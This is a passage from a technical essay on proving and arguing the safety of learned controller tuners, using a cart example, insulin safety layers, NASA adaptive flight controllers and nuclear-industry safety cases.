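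Zhao and colleagues avoid solving a quadratic program during operation. If the network's command meets all the constraints, their last layer passes it on. If not, the layer computes candidate commands on the edges of the constraints, discards any that violate another constraint, and picks the remaining one nearest to the network's command. A second network sets α as a function of the state.

On the task with three obstacles, each controller's score was how far its commands departed from those of a simple controller that ignored the obstacles. Lower scores mean less interference.

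| Controller | Mean squared departure | Share of constraint violations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter, α = 0.1 | 1,095 | 0 |
| Standard filter, α = 10 | 379 | 0 |
| Constraint layer with learned α | 226 | 0 |
| Ordinary network with a penalty | 19,000,000 | 2.7% |

Learning α reduced the interference by about 40% compared with the better filter, with a standard deviation of 95 over five training runs. Computing time for the test set fell less, from 13.6 s to 11.3 s. A second simulation kept a fixed-wing aircraft inside virtual fences.

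The method needs exact equations of motion and a valid barrier function, which someone has to find first. The theorem also assumes that some command always meets all the constraints, including the one with the learned α. Zhao and colleagues don't restrict the sign of α. On the cart, a negative α would lower the force limit below −2 N, leaving the layer with no valid command.

α would be a convenient number for a learned tuner to set, if it were kept between zero and some finite maximum. The cart's h doesn't depend on α, so changing α adds no term to the derivative of h. The cart stays off the wall whatever values the tuner chooses in that range and however quickly it changes them.

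### Switching to a simple back-up

A designer can also leave the learned controller unchanged and keep a simple, proven one as a back-up. A monitor checks whether the back-up could still keep the plant safe if it took over at the next update. If not, the back-up takes over now; otherwise the learned controller continues. Engineers often call this a Simplex architecture.

On the cart, the back-up could brake with 2 N until the cart stops and then switch to the safe gains, k = 20 and c = 10. With those gains, a cart starting from rest anywhere short of the wall never touches it, however the push varies within its 0.5 N bound. The monitor has to allow for what the learned controller might do before the next check. If the monitor checks every 10 ms, a cart moving at 0.3 m/s could speed up to 0.325 m/s between checks and would then need 38 mm in total to stop, instead of 30 mm.

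The monitor needs no information about the learned controller, which could be a network of any size. It needs only a model good enough to predict one step ahead and a set of states from which the back-up is safe. However, it intervenes more abruptly than a filter, which might trim the force by a tenth of a newton where the back-up would brake hard. If the monitor returns control too early, a bad policy can also make the cart lurch forwards and brake repeatedly.

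A small set of safe states reduces performance because the monitor has to intervene in many situations that the learned controller could have handled. A better back-up can enlarge this set and so improve performance, even though the back-up rarely runs.

### Capping insulin in an artificial pancreas

An artificial pancreas measures the glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and delivers insulin automatically. Good performance means bringing glucose down quickly after a meal. The danger is hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls too low. Insulin takes hours to act and the pump can't remove it, so a controller that keeps dosing while glucose is high can cause hypoglycaemia later.

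Insulin on board is the insulin that the body has received but not yet used. It matters for the same reason as the cart's speed, since it determines how much further glucose will fall even if the controller stops dosing. The controller can limit that fall only by suspending the infusion.

*Safety auxiliary feedback element for the artificial pancreas in type 1 diabetes* (Revert, Garelli and colleagues, 2013) presents a safety layer that limits insulin on board and works with any glucose controller. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* describes the layer's three parts. A model estimates the insulin on board from past doses. A sliding-mode block compares the estimate with a cap and switches on a signal when the estimate gets too high. A low-pass filter smooths the signal and adds it to the glucose target, and the higher target makes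 the controller deliver less insulin. Because the switching happens in software and is filtered, it doesn't wear out an actuator.

Under the same paper's formula, the controller's gain for someone who uses 45 units of insulin a day is 0.02 units an hour for each mg/dL of error. Raising the target by 100 mg/dL therefore cuts the infusion by 2 units an hour.

The cap is easy to enforce because insulin on board can only fall once the infusion stops. Unlike the speeding cart, this system always has a safe command. A large meal dose can still take the level past the cap in one step, and the layer can then only suspend the infusion and wait.

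The layer needs a model of how quickly insulin acts and a cap that suits the patient. It doesn't need a model of glucose, but it doesn't guarantee a safe glucose level, because an amount of insulin that is right after a large meal could be dangerous without the meal.

Revert and colleagues tested the layer on the ten adults in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts, and report that it is robust to sensor failures and excessive meal doses. *Postprandial response improvement via safety layer in closed-loop blood glucose controllers* simulated many controller tunings with and without the layer. A more aggressive tuning normally lowers the glucose peak after a meal but raises the risk of hypoglycaemia later. With the layer, both the peaks and the number of hypoglycaemic events fell, probably because the controller can dose strongly at first when the cap stops it from continuing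 too long. Neither study involved real patients.

Later work focuses on choosing the cap. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas* uses rules to adjust it. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* accounts for the same person responding differently to insulin at different times. It calculates a range for the insulin on board, then picks a stricter or looser cap based on the glucose trend and how far off the model's recent predictions were. An adaptive cap can improve performance, but its safety depends partly on those estimates.

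## Why few learned parameters are easier to assure

Engineers often recommend small networks for machines that can do harm, although a cap on insulin or a limit on λ works the same way for a small network as for a large one. Schöning and Pfisterer (2023), in *Safe and Trustful AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, argue that people distrust AI in control loops because its many parameters make complete testing impossible. They call for research on tiny networks with few trainable weights. The value of this advice depends on which parameters one counts.

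### Weights and outputs

The number of weights a network learns in training has little to do with the number of outputs it passes to the rest of the controller. A tuner for the sliding-mode cart, for example, has one output, λ, but may compute it with ten weights or ten million.

The earlier proof covers all of these networks, provided λ stays between 2 and 3 and its rate of change is capped as before. The proof holds for every path λ could take within those limits, including whichever path a network produces. An engineer can therefore swap in a larger network or retrain the old one without redoing the proof.

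Having a single output makes a controller easier to assure only if every sequence of outputs within its limits is safe. A network that commands the motor force has a single output, which the motor limits to ±2 N, but it drives the cart into the wall if it always outputs +2 N. A force range meets the condition only if it never lets the cart move towards the target.

When there are several output gains, the safe range of each depends on the others. Any c of at least 9 is safe with k = 20, but no c is safe with k = 8, because the spring then balances the worst push 62.5 mm past the target. The designer therefore has to find a safe region for all the gains together, which gets harder with each added gain.

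The number of weights starts to matter when the limits are too wide for such a proof. For example, λ = 10 is safe if the cart starts at rest within 48 mm of the target, but not from the standard start. A designer might allow values up to 10 and rely on the network to choose the high ones only for short moves. Someone then has to find out what the network computes.

### Testing every setting

Suppose a tuner picks fixed gains before the machine goes into service, and an engineer wants to test every setting it could pick. If each gain can take 100 values, 2 gains give 10,000 cases and 6 gains give 10¹². At one millisecond per simulation, testing every case takes ten seconds for 2 gains and more than thirty years for 6.

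A grid also leaves gaps, so the engineer needs to know how much the cart's furthest position can change between neighbouring points. For λ alone, this is easy to work out. From the standard start, under a steady push towards the wall, the furthest position rises by at most 37 mm per unit of λ. If the engineer tests 100 evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 10, it rises by at most 3.7 mm from one value to the next. Any λ between two tested values that both stop the cart at least 4 mm short of the wall is therefore safe.

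If the gains can change during a run, the number of cases multiplies again. A tuner that picks one of ten values of λ ten times a second can produce 10³⁰ different sequences in three seconds. Schöning and Pfisterer conclude that nobody can test all the behaviour of a loop with online tuning, and they advise against it for time-critical and safety-critical processes. They are more positive about AI that chooses fixed gains, because the usual safety evaluation still applies. Their point about testing is sound, but a proof can cover all the sequences at once.

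### How many random runs are enough

An engineer can also draw runs at random, each with its own push and sensor noise, and choose the setting that performs best among those that keep the limit in every run. For convex design problems, a theorem called the scenario bound gives a sufficient number of runs:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Here d is the number of parameters being tuned. With confidence 1 − β, the chosen design then violates the limit in at most a fraction ε of new runs.

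An example with one parameter shows why the number of parameters, d, matters. Suppose an operator records how far the cart overshoots in N runs, then moves the target as close to the wall as the largest overshoot allows. The run with that overshoot alone determines the target's position, and the chance that the next run overshoots further is 1/(N + 1). With d parameters, up to d runs can jointly determine the optimum, so the design fits those runs more closely than it fits new ones.

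The bound does not carry over directly to neural networks because it assumes convexity. Convexity requires, among other things, that if two settings satisfy the limit in a given run, every weighted average of them does too. A planned sequence of forces meets this requirement because the cart's position depends linearly on each force. The gains k and c generally do not meet it, and neither do a network's weights. Without convexity, more than d runs may affect the result, and training may stop somewhere other than the optimum.

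A cruder bound works without convexity, provided the design comes from a finite list of M settings. A setting that violates the limit in more than a fraction ε of runs has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^N of passing N independent runs. Adding up these chances over the whole list gives

N ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/β) + ln M).

The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶.

| Tuned parameters | Runs needed, convex problem | Runs needed, 100 possible values per parameter |
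|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,200 | 2,300 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 million | 4.6 million |

Checking six gains takes only about 4,100 random runs, although the full grid has 10¹² settings. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it allows a violation in one run out of a hundred and covers only the mix of conditions that the engineer sampled. The last row's figure is too low for a real network, since a weight stored in 32 bits can take billions of values. Allowing for that raises the figure to about 22 million runs.

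Both bounds apply when the engineer uses the same runs to tune the controller and as evidence. If the engineer freezes the controller and then tests it on fresh runs, about 1,400 runs without a violation support the same claim, however many parameters the controller has. If the controller fails and the engineer retrains it, the next test needs new runs. So where simulation is accurate and takes little compute, these statistical arguments give little reason to prefer a small tuner.

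Tests on real machines rarely include that many runs. Miller's *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* describes six research flights of a new controller on an F/A-18 in the autumn of 2010, totalling about five hours. Six flights are too few to support a claim about one run in a hundred, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation and analysis.

### Checking a network mathematically

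Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a statement holds for every input in a set, or to find an input for which it fails. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise, so each ReLU is either on or off. When the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check.

ReLU networks are hard to check because the number of possible on/off patterns can double with each added ReLU. Ten ReLUs have up to 1,024 patterns, and 300 have up to about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

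Verifiers often take much less time than the worst case. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods for possible use at the particle physics laboratory. The best tools bound many activation patterns at once and split a case only when the bound is too loose. They have verified properties of networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLUs, although the splitting can still take exponential time. Most of them check only a small neighbourhood around one input. For an image, that leaves much of the input space unchecked, but a tuner that reads only the cart's position and velocity has just two inputs, so an engineer can divide its input space into small squares and check them one by one.

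These tools check static properties, such as whether the output stays in a given range for a given set of inputs. In a feedback loop, each output affects the next input. Fink and colleagues rate the methods for feedback loops as less scalable than the best static ones, and most methods that compute the set of reachable states cover only a limited number of steps. General-purpose model checkers, which explore the possible states of a program, can check richer requirements, but in CERN's experience they don't suit deep networks or networks with many inputs.

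Small errors in a verifier's bounds can build up from step to step. Suppose the cart has k = 20, c = 10, no push, and a force that updates every 10 ms, and that its starting velocity is known exactly and its starting position to within 1 mm. If the verifier tracks separate intervals for position and velocity, without the relationship between them, its position interval grows to ±140 mm in three seconds, while the real uncertainty shrinks to less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Better methods track the relationship, but a nonlinear plant and a network both add error at every step.

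A learned tuner can sometimes avoid this problem. Once someone has proved that the cart is safe for every λ in some range, the network's output only has to stay in that range. This is a static requirement, and a line of code that clips λ can enforce it. Fink and colleagues likewise note that static tools can sometimes handle a requirement about a loop after someone has reformulated it. Static tools can also help check a Lyapunov or barrier function, but finding a valid function for a large nonlinear network is still a research problem.

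*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) bounds the difference between the loop that contains the network and a trusted reference loop, without following the loop step by step. In one example, a network with 13 hidden neurons controls a simulated robot arm with one joint, and the reference is the linear model the network learned to imitate. The method replaces the network with a range of possible slopes, and a bound that holds for every slope in the range also holds for the network. The network's maximum steepness therefore matters more than its number of weights, although tight limits on the slope are usually harder to compute for a large network.

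With θ for the arm's angle, θ_r for the reference angle and r for the command, the result is

√(∫(θ − θ_r)² dt) < 0.04 √(∫(r² + θ_r²) dt).

This bound limits a total over time. A deviation of 1 radian lasting a tenth of a millisecond adds only 0.01 to the left side if there is no other deviation, so the bound alone does not show that the arm stays within a band. Zenati and Aouf nevertheless use it to draw the band in which they expect the arm to stay. Their method can also bound the largest deviation, which an engineer would need to know to keep the arm clear of a wall or within a joint limit.

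The numbers given for the arm also conflict with the bound. Near the rest position, the network's torque pushes the arm away by about 11.2 per radian, while gravity pulls it back by only 10 per radian. With those slopes, the arm would drift away from rest when it should stay there, and no finite bound of this kind could hold. Either the slopes or the bound must be wrong. Such an error is easy to spot in a network this small because a reader can check the slopes by hand.

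### Three adaptive controllers on an F/A-18

NASA studied the trade-off between simplicity and performance in flight. By the mid-2000s, its researchers thought adaptive control could help a damaged aircraft, but they had trouble verifying controllers that change during flight. In 2009 NASA asked for ideas for new experiments, and simple adaptive controllers became one of its priorities.

Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues describe three designs that followed in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*. They assumed that simpler designs would cost less to verify and leave less room for software errors. Their idea of simplicity includes the number of learned parameters, the settings an engineer has to tune, the inputs and outputs that can fail or carry noise, and pieces of code that need special care, such as integrators and divisions.

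All three designs add a correction to a fixed baseline controller, which uses a model of the aircraft to work out how far to move the control surfaces. Let p be the roll rate and p_m the roll rate of a reference model that receives the same stick command. The basic design adds a roll acceleration θp, where θ is a learned parameter (no longer an angle) that changes at the rate

dθ/dt = Γ(p_m − p)p.

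Γ combines the learning rate with fixed constants. The update is the same as the one for k_y in the counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues, except for its sign. The pitch axis has one effective parameter of the same kind.

In simulation, the basic design sometimes adapted too far when the pilot made rapid commands or when θ could not represent the fault. The control surfaces reached their rate limits and the aircraft went unstable. The researchers therefore built a damped design, which has the same two parameters but learns more slowly during fast rotation and includes a term that restrains θ. They also built an offset design, which adds a second parameter to each axis, an acceleration σ that does not depend on the rotation rate.

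Test pilots tried the designs at 25,000 feet with simulated failures. One failure reduced the aircraft's pitch damping by 80%. Another reduced roll damping by 117%, which reversed its sign, so a roll tended to accelerate. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues report two more in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*. In one, moving the stick sideways also pitched the aircraft, and in the other, the left half of the horizontal tail was stuck.

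| Design | Effective learned parameters | Healthy aircraft | Reduced damping | Share of stick coupling removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | still handled well | slightly better, no significant side effects | about 25% |
| Damped | 2 | still handled well | better, but prone to oscillation with the pilot | generally in between |
| Offset | 4 | noticeably worse when chasing a target | ratings as good as the other two or better | about 50% |

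Pilots rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. On the healthy aircraft, one pilot gave the offset design a 5, meaning moderately objectionable deficiencies, for catching up with a target. The parameter σ oscillated and altered the response to his pitch commands, so he couldn't predict what the aircraft would do. With the coupled stick, however, the pilots gave the offset design the same rating for precise tracking as they gave the baseline controller on the healthy aircraft. Only one to three pilots rated each combination, so small differences mean little.

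The ratings also show the risk of optimising a single number. With reduced pitch damping, the damped design brought one pilot's tracking error down to about the level of the healthy aircraft. He still rated its handling worse, at 5 compared with 2 for the healthy aircraft, because of unwanted motions. With the stuck tail, the offset design greatly reduced another pilot's tracking error, but he rated it no better than the baseline. Training a tuner only to reduce tracking error would have rewarded both results.

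Schaefer and colleagues estimate an overall improvement of about 50% with two to four learned parameters. They note that the first step, from no adaptation to the basic design, probably adds more verification work than either of the later steps. They had no way to measure complexity, so they could not say how much work each extra parameter adds.

The safety of the test flights did not depend on the small number of parameters. According to Miller, the pilot could switch back to the aircraft's standard control laws at any time, and the research computer let the experimental controller stay engaged only under certain conditions. Hanson and colleagues chose a speed and altitude at which no unexpected movement of the control surfaces could overload the structure.

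### A limiter for the NF-15B's network

The F/A-18 designs were a deliberate simplification of the neural-network controller on NASA's NF-15B, the modified fighter used in the earlier learning experiments. According to Schaefer and colleagues, the older controller had six weights in the pitch axis, compared with one or two effective parameters in the F/A-18. The older controller's inputs included the pilot's pitch and roll commands, the pitch errors and the angle of attack.

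Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* how the team made the aircraft safe to fly with this network. The network ran on a single processor with no back-up copy. The main worry was a hardover, a wrong command that moves a control surface quickly and keeps it there. The pilots asked that switching the network off never change the vertical acceleration by more than 2 g or the sideways acceleration by more than 0.5 g.

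The first safety monitor switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded a set limit, such as a maximum acceleration. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor acted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. This is the same mistake as checking the cart's distance to the wall but ignoring its speed.

The team then added a "floating limiter", which puts a moving window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. The window follows the command slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge. The limiter then holds the command to the window's speed and stops the learning. If this lasts too long, the limiter switches the network off. In pitch, before any simulated failure, the time limit was a tenth of a second. In that time, a runaway command could grow by little more than 52 degrees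 per second squared, although the full range extended to 300.

With the floating limiter, the same simulated hardover produced a peak of about 2.3 g. In another simulation, the limiter kept the load on the forward fuselage well below 80% of the design limit; without it, the load exceeded 200%. The engineers repeated such tests with a hardover at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs.

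Like the limits on λ, the floating limiter restricts the range and rate of the output, whatever the weights are. The team could therefore select any of three networks in flight without designing a new limiter. A limiter that didn't depend on the weights was useful because they didn't always settle. In one test with no simulated failure, four weights in the yaw axis kept growing throughout, although they stayed small and had little effect on the aircraft.

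However, the team tuned the limiter in simulation and did not prove that it would work in every case. In a few simulations of severe failures, it switched the network off almost as soon as the network engaged. The speed of the window also depended on which simulated failure the test had selected, information the limiter would not have in a real emergency.

### Where small learned parts fall short

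A small model may be unable to represent the problem it has to correct. In the F/A-18's basic design, the pitch correction was a number multiplied by the pitch rate. The coupled stick produced a pitching motion that depended on the roll command, so no value of that number could cancel it. The controller could at best make the aircraft sluggish in pitch, which reduced both the unwanted motion and the motion the pilot wanted. When the pilot then pitched the aircraft on purpose, the sluggishness caused a new error, and the parameter moved back. The offset design did better because σ could follow the roll command.

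The same thing can happen on the cart. Suppose the track dips just before the target, so the push is 0.5 N towards the wall as the cart enters the dip and 0.5 N away from the wall as it leaves. A tuner that estimates the push with one constant cannot reduce its worst error below 0.5 N, so the switching term has to be as strong as it would be without an estimate. An estimate that depends on position could remove most of the error.

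A controller with few learned parameters can still fail, as the MH-96 did with three gains. The damped design on the F/A-18 had only two effective parameters, but it set off a severe roll oscillation between the aircraft and its pilot during one formation flight.

Hanson and colleagues traced this oscillation to the update law. At first θ cancelled the simulated loss of roll damping. Then the wake of the aircraft in front kept rolling the F/A-18 to one side, so the error p_m − p stayed positive on average. A positive error raises θ whenever the aircraft rolls in the positive direction. Within a few seconds θ rose to zero, which restored the full effect of the simulated failure, and then rose as far above zero as it had started below, which doubled that effect. The researchers recommend filtering out the steady part of the signals before θ adapts to them.

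A large network with firm limits can also be safer than a small one without them. With the single λ of 6.8 that the tuner chose, the sliding-mode cart hits the wall under the worst push. The cart never passes the target from the same start when a network with a million weights sets λ and can only choose values between 2 and 3.

Schöning and Pfisterer propose a similar design, in which a conventional controller supplies the command and the AI adjusts it only within fixed bounds. They also propose a design that switches to a conventional back-up, and recommend few trainable weights for its AI, although a proven back-up like the cart's works with a network of any size. A smaller network may still be easier to debug and to run on cheap hardware, but the designer should first decide how far the network's output can move.

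## What a safety case for a tuned controller has to show

Before a dangerous machine goes into service, its owner often has to convince an outside assessor that it is safe. In the UK nuclear industry and several others, the owner does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The owner starts with one broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until a proof, test or inspection can support each one directly. The assessor then looks for a claim that doesn't hold.

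### An argument for the cart

Suppose a network sets λ for the sliding-mode cart, and a few lines of ordinary code clip λ to between 2 and 3. The controller updates every 5 ms and reads the velocity to within 0.01 m/s, and a separate brake can grip the track with a force of 5 N. The broad claim is that the cart never hits the wall.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Staying below x = 0.05 m is the right limit | Hazard analysis, measurement of the track | A hazard that nobody thought of |
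| Every path λ can take between 2 and 3 keeps the cart below the limit | A proof that a second person has checked, plus track tests at both ends of the range | The model and the starting state |
| λ cannot leave that range, whatever the network does | Code inspection, tests with deliberately bad outputs | Values that slip through the clip |
| The push, the motor and the sensors stay within the margins the argument allows | Measurements beforehand, monitoring in use | Faults the monitor can't detect |
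| If they don't, the brake stops the cart in time | Tests with simulated faults, regular brake tests | A brake that has failed unnoticed |

Control theory can't support the claim about the limit. If x marks the front of the empty cart and someone loads a box that sticks out by 30 mm, the wall is effectively at x = 20 mm, and the rest of the argument uses the wrong limit.

The earlier proof shows that an ideal cart released at rest up to 0.53 m short of the target never passes it, however λ moves between 2 and 3. If the cart started a metre away, with λ = 3 and the worst push, it would arrive too fast and hit the wall. The safety case therefore has to state the permitted starting positions, and something has to enforce them.

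Even a simple clip can be coded wrongly. Computers use a special value, "not a number", for the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero, and any test of whether it is larger or smaller than something comes out false. Suppose the code raises λ to 2 if it is below 2 and lowers it to 3 if it is above 3. If the network outputs "not a number", the code leaves it unchanged, and s becomes "not a number" too. A controller that brakes when s > 0 and drives forwards otherwise would then drive the cart into the wall at full force. A safer clip accepts λ only if it lies between 2 and 3, and otherwise uses 2.

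The network must also be unable to delay the control loop or overwrite the clip's memory. This is easiest to show if the network runs on its own processor. If the safety case included the claim that the cart cancels the push exactly, code inspection would also have to cover the limit on how fast λ changes.

Nobody can prove that the push will stay below 0.5 N, so a monitor has to check. Under full braking the cart should slow by at least 1.5 m/s², or 0.075 m/s in 50 ms. Each velocity reading may be off by 0.01 m/s, so the measured drop between two readings may be off by 0.02 m/s. To avoid false alarms, the monitor can react only when the measured drop is below 0.055 m/s. It is certain to react only when the true drop is below 0.035 m/s, which corresponds to a push above 1.3 N, so it may miss pushes between 0.5 and 1.3 N. With these delays and sensor errors, a steady push of 1.3 N would take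 the cart about 29 mm past the target, which is less than the 50 mm between the target and the wall.

The same check detects a weak motor or an overloaded cart if the braking weakens enough. It misses a velocity reading that is always 0.1 m/s too low, because a constant error doesn't change the measured drop in velocity. With λ = 2, that error alone would take the cart to the wall. The controller can catch it by comparing the velocity reading with the change in position, since the two would disagree by 20 mm over 0.2 s.

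The cart needs the brake because switching the motor off is not a safe response. With the motor off, a 0.5 N push would carry the cart from the target to the wall in less than half a second. The brake stops the cart at least 20 mm short of the wall if it acts within 0.1 s of when the motor should have started braking, even with the motor stuck at full force towards the wall and a 0.5 N push in the same direction.

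### The glovebox sandbox

In 2023 two of the main regulators of UK nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency, tried out arguments of this kind in a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, regulators and industry work out together how to justify a new technology, without the regulators committing to approve it. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the eight-month project. A panel of experts helped choose two uses of AI, and Adelard, a safety consultancy, drafted a mock safety case. Participants in a first workshop challenged it and picked four difficult topics for each use to examine in depth at later workshops.

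One use was a robotic glovebox. A glovebox is a sealed container in which technicians handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. In the proposal, robot arms would do the handling. Either a person would steer them remotely while the AI used force feedback to prevent collisions, or the AI would carry out the task while a person supervised. (The other use was deciding which parts of a plant to inspect for defects.)

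The group did not think the AI component's reliability could currently be quantified, and thought that reliability numbers could encourage the wrong behaviour. It noted that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, the standard grade of reliability for safety equipment, had failed. ONR and the Environment Agency therefore advise analysts to set the AI's probability of failure to 1 where its failure could have significant consequences, until someone finds a way to assess the uncertainty.

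The rest of the system then has to be safe on its own. For an autonomous glovebox, the group thought the key engineering change was a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault, so that a physical barrier limits the harm instead of code. On the cart, a failure probability of 1 means that the network always picks the worst permitted λ, and the proof already covers that case.

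The group also recommended locking the algorithm and controlling any modification to it. It thought continuously learning systems could serve as aids with no safety role, but that their use in safe operation was unlikely to be justifiable. Such systems might also conflict with nuclear site licence conditions on plant modifications and operating instructions. Even a locked algorithm can perform differently as motors age or the lighting changes, so the group wanted monitoring for drift. ONR and the Environment Agency stress that all these findings come from two specific cases and are not formal regulatory positions.

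Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) offered the sandbox a mock safety case for such a glovebox, which they describe in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*. They took real hardware with two robot arms and imagined adding an AI that uses cameras to find a sample and decides how to move it through cutting, cleaning and packaging. This task is much wider than choosing a gain, and they had completed only the early stages of the safety case.

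Their method still applies to the cart. At each decision, the analysts compare the true state of the world with the system's estimate of it and look for hazards where the two differ, as in the constant velocity error above. But the method cannot confirm that the analysts have considered every relevant condition, so Mulvana and colleagues relied on peer review. The claim about the cart's limit would have to rest on similar judgement.

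In 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The document recommends the simplest technology that will do the job, and sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. AI-optimised control may fall into the most demanding group, in which a failure could be serious and people may not have time to check the output before it takes effect. In that case, either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must make up for its failures. The document is neither a requirement nor guidance.

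### Adelard on learning, testing and monitors

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, a study completed for ONR in March 2026, considers AI that optimises control parameters within a preset range. It gives this as an example of a system that might tolerate any failure of the AI, provided someone has shown that every combination of parameters in the range is safe.

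Adelard adds that this is not enough to justify using the AI, because a random number generator confined to the same range would be just as safe. British nuclear operators have to reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable, so they would also have to show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative.

The cart in the table fails that test if the only aim is speed. Without a push, the cart can never move faster at any position than a constant λ = 3 allows, so no network confined to the range from 2 to 3 can bring it within 1 cm of the target sooner than the 1.13 s that λ = 3 takes. The earlier schedule, which raises λ well above 3 during the slide, takes only 0.84 s. To get that faster time, the designer would have to prove the controller safe over a wider range, or over a range that grows as the cart nears the target.

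Adelard says nobody can currently predict how a component that keeps learning during operation will change, so operators can use one only where they can tolerate anything it might do. For the wall, the clipped λ meets this condition, but the sandbox group wanted the algorithm locked. Locking the network has advantages even when safety doesn't require it, because evidence that the network improves performance would go out of date as the network changed.

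Testing supports weaker conclusions about a network than about ordinary software. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values because they can predict what happens in between, but a network can go wrong far from any boundary a tester would think to check. Any change to a network's training, even to the order of the data, can alter its behaviour everywhere, so Adelard expects complete retesting after a change. Retraining the cart's network would invalidate the tests of its benefit but not the tests of the clip.

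Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor:

- An environment monitor checks that the inputs and operating conditions are ones the AI can handle.
- A health monitor looks at the AI's internal state, such as its confidence in an answer.
- A behaviour monitor checks the outputs and keeps them within safe bounds.

Health monitors get the least support. Adelard warns against treating a network's confidence value as a probability and notes that such a monitor usually depends on the component it is supposed to check. It also advises against relying heavily on detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data.

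Behaviour monitors need bounds that are both safe and useful, and these are hard to choose. A vehicle that never moves is safe but useless, and one that can't detect certain objects may work well until it encounters one. The monitor also has to detect early enough that the system is approaching a bound. The cart's clip avoids this second problem because it changes the number before the number affects the force. The braking check has to wait 50 ms for evidence, so the cart needs a margin and a brake.

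The study distinguishes simple models from others only in passing. It says that predicting the effect of a modification is infeasible for all but the simplest models, and that decision trees may be easier to understand than other models but less effective. It sets no threshold for the number of weights and offers no lighter assessment for small networks. The AI's degree of control matters more. A tuner would belong to the study's "limited control" category, which includes AI that changes a parameter up to a set limit. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for this and less autonomous categories before attempting full autonomy.

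In UK nuclear practice, the developer of safety software must show that the production process was excellent, and an independent team must assess the finished product. Adelard doubts that most trained networks could meet either requirement, but the clip and the switching law are short enough to meet both.

### Aircraft certification and published standards

Aviation has faced the same problem with adaptive controllers. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes the conventional route to certification. Engineers prove that the control law is stable on a model of the aircraft, with enough margin for differences between the model and the real aircraft. They then show that the software implements the law exactly and confirm the result in flight tests. Rushby cites the software guidance DO-178B, which DO-178C has since replaced.

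An adaptive controller fits this route badly because its conventional and adapting parts share the control task and can interfere with each other, and because part of the model doesn't exist until the aircraft is flying. Rushby thinks advanced control theory could solve both problems. Another objection is that the software is not a fixed, deterministic algorithm, but this is a weaker objection to a locked network, which always gives the same output for the same input.

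Rushby is sceptical of adaptive control for damaged aircraft, because the damage the controller must handle is almost impossible to specify in advance. He sees more promise in using it to reduce how many sets of gains an aircraft needs. A conventional aircraft may need as many as 30, for different speeds, heights and weights, and someone has to certify each one. In a Simplex arrangement, a few crude but certified controllers could back up an untrusted adaptive one, with a Lyapunov function as the monitor.

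He also suggests arguing that the conventional part keeps the aircraft stable if the adaptation stays small, and that the adaptation stays small if the conventional part works well. A monitor could enforce a limit on the adaptation. Clipping λ applies the same idea to the cart.

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, work through an argument for a neural network controller with a safety filter, using the US military's airworthiness criteria. In the two sections they examined, which were the most relevant to autonomous control, most criteria needed no special treatment, but two called for a check of the whole control function, which is impractical for a complex network. For these two, they argue that every command passes through the filter and that the filter outputs only commands that satisfy the safety constraints.

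This transfers most of the work to the filter. To show that its barrier functions are correct, the applicant needs, among other things:

- a specification of each safety constraint, with peer review and sign-off by the authority
- a model of the vehicle, checked against more detailed simulation
- a table of the largest disturbances, based on standards, published research and expert review
- documented delays and a reviewed derivation of each barrier function
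- simulations and an analysis of unusual cases.

The cart's safety argument would need almost the same list. Rowanhill and colleagues designed an abstract architecture, so their argument has not yet been tested in certifying a real aircraft. They also note that one of the two criteria concerns software hazards in general, but their argument for it covers only those that the filter's constraints prevent.

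International standards bodies published two relevant documents in 2024, which Adelard summarises. One of them, ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives guidance on three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The cart fits the second, since its clip, monitor and brake are conventional. The document also covers verification and risk control and reduction, and is intended to be consistent with IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

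Under ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to road vehicles, developers should address unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults, and argue that no unreasonable risk remains. The document also describes properties of AI systems that developers can use in this argument.

### Does the network need assurance of its own?

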